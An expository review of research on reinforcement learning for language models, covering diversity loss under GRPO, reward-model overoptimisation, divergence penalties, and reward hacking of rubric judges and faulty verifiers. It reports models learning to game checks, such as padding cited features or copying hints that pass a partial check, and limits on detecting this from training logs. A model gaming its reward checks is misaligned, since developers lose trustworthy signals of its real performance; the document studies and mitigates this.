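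One argument starts from the small number of responses sampled per problem in training, often eight. If one of the eight is correct, the natural estimate of the success rate is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)^256, or about 10⁻¹⁵ below 1. Further updates on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but they can still concentrate the policy. Most updates go to such problems, starting with the first pass over the data.

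Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. This matches the later part of Yue's GRPO run. But the base model's pass@256 was 79.7%, so stopping after the fifth pass would have kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy but avoided only about half of the loss in pass@256.

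The saturation argument explains why these updates cannot raise pass@256, but not why they lower it. The success rate on a problem would have to fall from 1/8 to about 1% before there was a noticeable chance that all 256 attempts would fail. More plausibly, the damage spreads through shared parameters to problems the model rarely solves, as it spread from Persian to Siamese cats in Fan's classifier.

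An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the main claim. When they restricted updates to problems with no correct response among the eight sampled, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate. However, when all eight responses are wrong, this training can only make the sampled errors less likely, and standard GRPO would get no training signal at all. The base model could also solve some of these problems with more attempts. If it has a 90% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, it will still fail all of its first eight attempts 93% of the time.

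The base model failed 265 test problems in all 256 attempts. After two passes of ordinary training, the model solved 70 of these at least once in 256 attempts, but at the end of training it solved only 38. Meanwhile, it stopped solving 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

Some of these changes are sampling noise, since a second set of 256 attempts by the unchanged base model would also solve a few problems that the first set missed. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the success rate had not changed, a problem with five successes in total would have all of them in the later set only 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 38 final gains had at least five successes after training, while 32 of the 152 losses had at least five before training. The evidence is therefore much stronger for losses than for gains, but all of it comes from one training set and one run per method.

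Other work suggests that reinforcement learning may extend what a model can solve under the right conditions. In the controlled experiments of *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pre-training had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Pre-training covers standard mathematics and programming well, which may be why Yue and colleagues saw no such gain.

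*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models after training that included a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the limit of their ability. The teacher supplies reasoning that the model might never have found alone, so the result shows that training can widen coverage, but not that reward alone can. Yue's conclusion seems to hold for ordinary training recipes on familiar tasks, but it seems too strong as a general limit on reinforcement learning.

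### When narrowing does no harm

A user who wants one correct answer usually gains from the training even if it removes alternatives. In Chen's comparison on the MATH-500 benchmark, the GRPO model did better than the base model with up to four attempts and worse with eight or more. On AIME 2025 it was ahead with up to eight attempts, and with 256 it solved two fewer of the 30 problems than the base model.

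The benefit of hundreds of attempts also depends on recognising the right answer. A proof checker or a set of tests can do that, but a majority vote often can't, because the right answer may appear only once. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared two trained models whose pass@32 differed by up to eight points on ordinary mathematics benchmarks. The differences were much smaller when each model answered by majority vote.

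Extra modes are more clearly useful when circumstances change. d'Aliberti and colleagues compared an ordinary Dr. GRPO model with one they had trained to keep more modes. They took four correct answers from each, then withdrew an option, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any answer still worked. The more varied model was more likely to have an answer that still worked, by 20 percentage points in graph colouring and by 8 to 10 in Countdown, Python and Pantry. In algebra, where both models had almost no variety, the difference was 0.1 points. The models differed in other ways too, so diversity may not explain the whole advantage. d'Aliberti and colleagues also caution that a different solution can be riskier or more expensive even when it passes the check.

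Narrowing can also harm training, because identical responses earn equal rewards and give GRPO no learning signal. In the Python runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, all responses earned the same reward in 98.5% of groups. The model could no longer learn from most of its mistakes because it had stopped producing alternatives to them.

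## When a rising score stops meaning better answers

A policy can settle into a narrower range of answers even when its reward is correct. When the reward is a faulty proxy, the same updates can also make the answers worse while the score keeps rising. We can't tell from Hu and colleagues' final accuracy figures when the answers start getting worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already made the first careful measurement of such a turning point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using general instructions instead of reasoning problems.

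### The gold-model experiments

Finding the turning point requires the true reward of many responses, and human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they trained each proxy on 90,000 of this "gold" model's comparisons between pairs of responses.

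The researchers then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using PPO and best-of-n selection separately. They ran PPO mostly without a KL penalty. Best-of-n selection draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's parameters. The gold model scored the results but was not used in the optimisation.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 responses gives a KL of 5.9. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

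$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The score is relative to the initial policy. A larger α means a faster rise, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. (This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.) Both constants depend on the method and the proxy.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

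Setting the slope to zero shows where each curve peaks. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β, with a gold score of α²/4β. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β times that distance. With invented constants:

| Method | α | β | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.15 | 11.1 | 1.67 | 44 |
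| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 148 |

In the first row, the peak comes at about 1,400 samples, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Best-of-n avoids the worst of the decline only because reaching it would take too many samples. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one. In the unpenalised PPO runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

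Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Results for individual prompts can differ a lot from the average. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the highest-scoring under a small proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. The gold model thus scored potholes above the correct answer, a sponge, so its scores count as the truth only because the experiment defines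 them that way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### A penalty that worked like early stopping

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty, which might be expected to keep the policy where the proxy is reliable, did not improve the gold score at a given KL. They tried several strengths of penalty, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalised runs reached higher proxy scores at a given KL, but all the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL. The penalty only made them settle at an earlier point on that curve. This helps a developer who would otherwise train past the peak, but it doesn't raise the peak. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

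Their formula suggests that fresh labels would help more. If developers split a run into k rounds and train a new proxy for each, the final gold score rises by β·d·log k, assuming the constants stay the same and the rounds' distances sum to d. In the last row of the table, four rounds would add about 2.5 to a peak of 1.79. Gao and colleagues did not test this extrapolation.

### How much the preference data can support

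Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K. The gain in true reward is then at most

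$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the chance that any given response is a relevant answer to the prompt.

The proof limits the policy's gain in two ways. First, a policy that stays within a KL of K cannot gain more than σ√(2K), however good its information. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data give no reason to prefer any response outside that set, so the policy can do no better than pick the best one inside it. The best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

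The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by only about 2.3 nats. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-N selection reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The data clearly rule out √M and M but barely separate √(log M) from log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy's peaks slightly better.

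The formula also levels off instead of falling, so it explains why further optimisation stops helping but not why it does harm. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula only with best-of-N and a reweighting of fixed samples, so we don't yet know whether it holds when the policy itself is trained.

### Why the turn happens

Choosing the response with the highest score favours good responses, but also those whose scores are too high for their quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

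The winner's curse makes the proxy overestimate the selected answers, but it need not make those answers worse. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy then has an expected true reward 1 point above average, and one that scores 4 points above has an expected true reward 2 points above. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated best-of-N with a proxy whose correlation with the true reward was 0.5. With 4,096 samples, selection achieved 50.2% of the gain that selecting by the true reward would have given, with no decline. Gao and colleagues used the same reasoning to conclude that this kind of noise could not explain their falling gold scores.

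For the true reward to fall, the responses at the very top of the proxy's ranking have to be worse than those a little further down. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw and gets the highest possible proxy score, although its true quality is only average. The proxy scores all other responses correctly. Quality is in standard deviations above the average:

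| Responses drawn | KL | Chance that an exploit wins | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

This proxy is right on 99.9% of ordinary samples, so a test on a few hundred of them would probably miss the flaw. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes overoptimisation in best-of-N to reward models that are accurate only on typical responses, and proposes lowering the scores of unusual responses.

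Khalaf and colleagues go further, offering a proof that as n grows, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If true quality follows a sine wave in the logarithm of a response's distance from the top of the ranking, the best-of-n average also rises and falls indefinitely. The conclusion holds if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking, as in the table. A developer who doesn't know whether this condition holds can't be sure the first peak is the highest.

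### When a KL limit gives no protection

In the last table, the exploits take over only as the KL grows, so a limit on KL would prevent most of the damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a limit can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. It proves that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

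The construction is simple. Choose a threshold t, and raise the probability of scoring above it to c/t. These responses score at least t, so they add about c to the average. Suppose that the reference model scores above t with probability 1/t³, and that c is 10:

| | t = 1,000 | t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding t under the reference model | one in a billion | one in 10¹⁸ |
| Chance under the new policy | 1% | 0.001% |
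| Approximate gain in average proxy reward | at least 10 | at least 10 |
| KL | 0.15 | 0.0003 |

The KL falls because the policy changes its behaviour less and less often. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the same gain would require a KL of about 10 however high the threshold. The true reward stays close to the reference model's because nearly all responses are the same as before. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to this combination of an enormous score and no real gain.

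Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

Heavy tails are probably not the usual cause of overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. A policy that gave the highest-scoring text they found as 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the reference model, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. They suspect that Gao's curves turned downward because the proxy's errors were not independent of quality, so the most overrated responses tended to be bad. A pass/fail check can't have heavy-tailed errors, because its reward never exceeds 1.

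### Penalties that charge more for rare responses

KL is lenient towards rare responses because it depends on the logarithm of a probability ratio. If the policy writes a response 1,000 times as often as the reference model, the logarithm is only 6.9. The χ² divergence uses the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

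For the two policies in the heavy-tail table, χ² is about 100,000 and 100 million, so even a loose limit would exclude them.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a more general argument for χ². They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the reference model's own behaviour, where r is positive. They then prove that

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ \geq\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

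where each Δ is the change in average reward from the reference model, and each σ is the standard deviation of that reward under the reference model. If r is 0.8 and a policy gains 1.5 standard deviations on the proxy at a χ² of 4, its true reward has risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.7 but χ² to 9, the bound is negative and guarantees no improvement.

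Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties with PPO in several settings. In the language-model setting, a larger reward model again stood for the truth:

| Policy | True reward (median of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 |
| PPO without a penalty | 9.16 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| PPO with a χ² penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty was used. KL and χ² differed by less than the spread of the KL runs, although the χ² runs were more consistent. These figures are for the best strength of each penalty, which a developer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess. They also don't show whether the unpenalised run would have done as well if stopped early, as Gao's result suggests it might.

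The Rényi divergences are a family that includes KL at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting the divergence at any order above 1 also limits how far the proxy reward can rise, for a class of heavy tails somewhat lighter than the power law above.

In their GRPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues raised a proxy's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping the sign, which preserves the ranking but makes the outliers enormous. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model. With higher-order Rényi penalties, the relation between proxy and gold scores was steadier. This supports the theory, but the researchers created the heavy tails themselves, since the original scores looked light-tailed.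 They also used the same penalty coefficient for every order. A Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher-order penalties were also stronger, which may explain part of the improvement.

### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

A model can still improve when trained with a poor check on its reasoning. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) used GRPO to train a model with about a billion parameters on school mathematics, rewarding only the correct format. After 80 steps, 97% of the responses had that format. Accuracy also improved, but the gains in two runs were only 30% and 16% of the gain from training with an exact check of the answers.

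Answers to open-ended questions cannot be checked exactly, so developers often score them with rubrics. A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for one prompt, such as a fact the answer should mention. A language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with rubric rewards. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical answers, the weak judge's marks matched those of a panel of three frontier models on 83% of criteria, and the strong judge's on 92%.

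With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. On medical questions, this share grew from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The two judges made similar mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

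Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark not used in training, confirmed the reversal. The run with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost 25% of its gain over the base model. The run with the strong judge was still improving when it ended at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so the peak might fall at a different step in another run.

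HealthBench also uses rubrics, which makes the strong judge's result less reassuring. The panel of three models preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the base model on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the training rubrics, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without a rubric. Without the rubric, it rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, so adding material usually raised the score, a fault in the rubric that a better judge can't correct.

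### An exact check on the reasons given

These experiments still used other models as stand-ins for the true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role, and the model has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can find every smallest set of features that is enough to determine a decision. The true reward combines precision, the share of the cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a smallest sufficient set that the model cited.

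They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with a simple relative of GRPO, replacing the exact check with various faulty ones. The true reward on unseen rule sets started at 0.731. Two numbers in a row are two runs:

| Check used as the reward | True reward after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Are the cited features sufficient? | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.692 |
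| Is the decision right? | 0.714 |
| Exact, but with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Exact, but unable to tell similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Exact, with 5% random errors per feature | 0.821 |
| Exact, with 15% random errors per feature | 0.678, 0.648 |

The sufficiency check did the most damage. In the first run, the proxy reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the outcome. Adding features never makes a set less sufficient, so the check could not penalise padding. The recall-only check had the same weakness.

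Several other faults did little or no harm. When the check was missing a rule, it understated the true reward by more than 0.3 at the end of training, yet the model did about as well as with the exact check. The algorithm compares responses to the same prompt, so an error that shifts all their scores equally cancels out. The harm depends on how often the check scores the worse of two explanations higher. In an audit before training, this happened in 21% of comparisons for the sufficiency check and 3% for the check that confused similar features. The language-model judge also ranked explanations well, although this result comes from a single run with one judge.

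The size of the damage is uncertain. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten runs with different software and settings. In every run, the true reward was lower than with the exact check, but only by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the original runs. They tested several explanations, but none accounted for the difference.

The check on the decision alone is the closest to ordinary RLVR. It ranked faithful and unfaithful explanations no better than chance, since both usually came with the right decision. Its score reached the maximum almost immediately, after which 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. On harder problems, where some responses still fail, the updates continue, but sound and unsound responses that pass get the same reward, so neither kind has an advantage in gaining probability.

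## How wrong answers that pass the check take over

A pass/fail check gives every response it accepts the same reward, so training treats an accepted error, a wrong response that passes the check, as if it were correct. The pressure that narrows a policy to one correct method can therefore narrow it to an accepted error instead. The hacked share, which is the fraction of accepted responses that are accepted errors, tracks this shift.

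### What the ideal policy inherits

Under a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between any two responses with equal rewards. The hacked share on each question therefore stays the same as in the reference model, at any penalty strength β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this prediction as a baseline and measures how far real training departs from it.

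In the earlier example, two accepted answers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and rejected answers make up the other 0.60. Suppose only one of the accepted answers is right. If the rarer one is wrong, the hacked share is 25%, and at small β the ideal policy is right about 75% of the time. If the more common one is wrong, the hacked share is 75%, and the ideal policy is right only about 25% of the time. Accuracy improves over the reference model in both cases, but it can't exceed the right answer's share of the probability that the reference model gives to accepted answers.

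The prediction holds for each question separately. A hacked share pooled across all questions can rise even when the share on each question stays the same. Suppose a model passes an easy question 90% of the time, always with correct answers, and a hard one 10% of the time, with wrong answers in half of those passes. The pooled hacked share is 5%. If training raises both pass rates to 100% without changing the hacked share on either question, the pooled share rises to 25%. Li and colleagues calculate that this effect alone would add 0.057 to the pooled share in their experiment, so they average the per-question shares instead.

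### When the hacked share grows

Because of the rich-get-richer effect, ordinary gradient ascent shifts the odds between equally rewarded answers toward the more common one. If the rarer answer in the example is wrong, five steps lower the hacked share from 25% to 15%. If the more common answer is wrong, the same five steps raise the hacked share from 75% to 85%, and the right answer starts to lose probability after the third step even though the pass rate keeps rising.

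Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a general condition that also covers models whose responses share parameters. They divide responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H, for hacks) and rejected ones (N), and assume that the check never rejects a correct response. For each group, the vector s is the gradient of the logarithm of the group's total probability, so it points in the direction that raises that probability fastest. If p is the pass rate and q the hacked share, exact gradient ascent gives

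$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p(1-p)\left[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2\right]$$

The hacked share grows whenever the bracket is positive.

The term containing q is the hack bias, and it is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. This creates a feedback loop, because a larger share pushes the update harder towards these errors, other things being equal.

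The other term is leakage from learning correct answers. It is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. For example, if a check covers only the last two digits of an answer, learning to get those digits right might favour copying them from somewhere more than working them out. Leakage can also be negative, in which case learning the task favours correct answers over accepted errors.

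With one question and a separate logit for each group, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the share grows only if q is above one half. This is the rich-get-richer rule again. With shared parameters, the tipping point can be anywhere. Moya and colleagues built a simulated task with eight prompts, in which the leakage started at −1 and the hack bias at 4q, so the tipping point was initially 25%. They started each run with a pass rate of two thirds, and the pass rate rose in every case. Correctness rose throughout when the initial hacked share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

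They then kept the initial share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. With leakage of +1, correctness rose briefly, then began to fall. With leakage of −3, it didn't fall during the run. So even a developer who knew the hacked share exactly couldn't predict whether it would rise or fall without also knowing how the model represents its failures.

Correctness can rise even as the hacked share grows. It equals p(1 − q), where p is the pass rate and q is the hacked share, so it falls only if the increase in q outweighs the increase in p. If the pass rate rises from 60% to 70% while the hacked share rises from 30% to 35%, correctness improves from 42% to 45.5%. If the hacked share rises to 45% instead, correctness drops to 38.5%.

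### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that training logs alone can't guarantee that a developer will notice when wrong answers that pass the check are taking over, even if the logs contain every prompt, response, reward, gradient and parameter value.

Suppose a faulty check accepts both 1200 and 1250 as the product of 48 and 25. The rewards would be the same if 1250 were the right answer and 1200 the error, so training would produce the same updates and the same record. A monitor that uses only the record must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. No cure is guaranteed for the same reason, since an update that makes 1250 less likely without hurting 1200 helps if 1200 is correct but does damage if 1250 is.

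The theorem applies only to methods that add no knowledge of the task beyond what the check supplies. Anyone who can multiply knows which answer is right, so having a person read the responses adds such knowledge, as does having a second model read them. Methods such as watching reward curves or penalising large gradients add none. They may work on a particular task, but they can't guarantee fewer errors with no loss of correct answers.

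Similarly, Moya and colleagues show that a KL penalty limits how far the probability of accepted errors can move from its starting value, but the limit is loose at ordinary settings. With an initial pass rate of 50% and β at 0.04, their formulas give a maximum change of 2.5, which has no effect because a probability can't change by more than 1. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 would require a β of about 25, which would leave almost no room for learning.

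### Correcting the policy with audits

The missing information can come from audits, in which someone checks whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use the audited errors to estimate the direction in parameter space that makes accepted errors more likely, and move the model the opposite way. Because all responses share parameters, this correction can also make correct answers less likely, so they remove the part of it that lies along the reward gradient. To first order, the remaining correction does not change how fast the pass rate grows, so any probability it takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers.

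They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given rule, but the check looked only at the last pair. Every prompt included a hint whose last pair was right and whose other digits were wrong, so copying the hint passed the check. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. It then trained for 20 rounds of GRPO, with 16 responses in each. These are the results on test prompts, averaged over five runs:

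| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | a quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

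GRPO alone almost eliminated correct answers while the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses, which took an average of 72 labels per run, reversed the outcome.

A few true labels helped a lot, and more than the projection did. Accuracy after five rounds was 85% with the projection and 66% without it, but the unprojected correction finished at least as high. That correction amounts to subtracting a penalty for audited errors from the reward.

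The experiment's setup also made both hacking and auditing easier. The demonstrations had taught the model to copy, and accepted errors already outnumbered correct answers when GRPO began, so the rich-get-richer effect favoured copying. Random audits easily find errors that common. If only 1% of accepted responses were errors, 72 audits would miss all of them about half the time. The audit labels were also perfect, whereas human reviewers would make some mistakes.

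### Wrong answers that many questions share

Copying the hint also had the advantage of working on every prompt. Li and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the effect of sharing, using single-digit multiplication with 64 questions and 100 possible two-digit answers. The policy was a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters, small enough for them to calculate the probability of every answer to every question at every step.

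For each of the 64 questions, the check accepted the correct product and one designated wrong string out of 99 possible wrong answers. The setups ranged from a different wrong string for each question to the same one for all of them, so the false-positive rate was the same throughout. Supervised training, which included a small proportion of the accepted errors, gave the model an initial accuracy of 44% and a hacked share of 0.128.

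After reinforcement learning, the average hacked share was 0.025 and accuracy was 97.4% when only one question accepted each wrong string. When all the questions accepted the same wrong string, the hacked share was 0.160 and accuracy was 84.0%. Sharing the error lowered accuracy by 13 points, although a standard audit of the check would have found no difference between the two cases.

This happens because all the questions train the same weights. Suppose the wrong string is 97. Training makes 97 more likely when the check accepts it on a question and less likely when the check rejects it, and both effects carry over to other questions. If V is the pass rate, an accepted answer has an advantage of 1 − V and a rejected one has an advantage of −V. If the model is equally likely to answer 97 on every question and the effects carry over equally, 97 tends to gain probability when the fraction of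 questions on which it is accepted is greater than V.

The pass rate started at about 47.5%. A string accepted on 16 of the 64 questions (25%) would therefore lose probability from the start. A string accepted on 48 (75%) would gain probability at first, then lose it once the pass rate rose above 75%. Only a string accepted on all 64 would never be pushed down.

In a real model, what matters is the share of the model's probability of answering 97 that falls on questions that accept it, weighted by how strongly the questions influence one another. The raw fraction only approximates this. Li and colleagues checked this rule against the exact effect of other questions' updates. It gave the right direction in 93% of cases when averaged over questions, but in only 70% for individual questions. The rule omits influences about as large as the ones it includes, so it is a guide to the direction but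 can't predict the final result.

The evidence that sharing parameters matters is stronger. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the same transformer, the hacked share no longer depended on how many questions accepted the string. When every question accepted the string, the separate copies reduced the hacked share by 0.090 and reached 95.9% accuracy. In another control, they started every run from the same model and varied only which questions accepted the string. The shared model suppressed the string more than a model with separate parameters did, unless every question accepted it.

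### Learning rate and luck

The rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is much less certain than the difference between 0.025 and 0.160. Of the ten runs with a fully shared string, five ended with hacked shares below 0.1, four between 0.14 and 0.22, and one at 0.56. The median is 0.11, which is below the starting value. Without the highest run, the mean would be 0.114. On this evidence, sharing the error removed the suppression but did not reliably cause amplification.

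Larger steps gave a clearer result. The table shows the average change in the hacked share from its starting value:

| Optimiser and learning rate | Each question has its own wrong string | All questions share one |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam, 0.001 (the main result) | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO with sampled responses, 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
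| Plain gradient steps, 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |

A shared string always did better than separate ones, but the learning rate determined whether either gained or lost overall. For the main result, Li and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.001 because it was the smallest whose final reward was within 0.001 of the best, a rule that needs no true labels. With a fully shared string, the final reward rounded to 1.000 at learning rates of both 0.001 and 0.003, so a developer who picked 0.003 would have seen the same score even though most of the accepted responses were wrong.

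As the theory predicts, a KL penalty moved the policy back towards inheritance, but this was harmful here. When each question had its own wrong string, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 returned the hacked share to its starting value and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty preserved errors that ordinary training removed.

These results also affect which faults in a check a developer should repair first. Li and colleagues trained a model on both kinds of error, with a check that accepted two wrong strings for each question, one specific to that question and one shared by all 64 questions. They then compared making the check reject the shared string on every question with making it reject the 64 question-specific strings. Each repair removed the same number of accepted errors, 64.

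At a learning rate of 0.003, removing the shared string left the model 38 points more accurate than removing the separate strings, with a 95% interval from 22 to 55. At 0.001 the gap was 8 points, 98.7% against 90.9%. Models with separate parameters for each question had a gap of 6 points, so sharing parameters explains most of the larger gap but perhaps none of the smaller one. The reward stayed at 0.973 or above after either repair, so a developer could not have used it to tell which repair had worked better.

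### Inheritance or amplification

Studies of larger models have reached different conclusions about how much an imperfect check matters. Some find that training still works when the check makes many errors, or that the model only keeps mistakes it already made. Others find that the model learns to exploit the check's faults, which makes their effects worse. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies define "error" differently.

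In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems and randomly reversed the test results, drawing new errors each time a problem was used. In their main experiment, each reversal applied to the whole group of responses to a problem. This flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so at a 20% error rate the average update has the same direction but 60% of the size. At every error rate tested up to 20%, validation scores stayed within one point of those from training without errors, though the uncertainty at 20% allows a loss of nearly 3 points.

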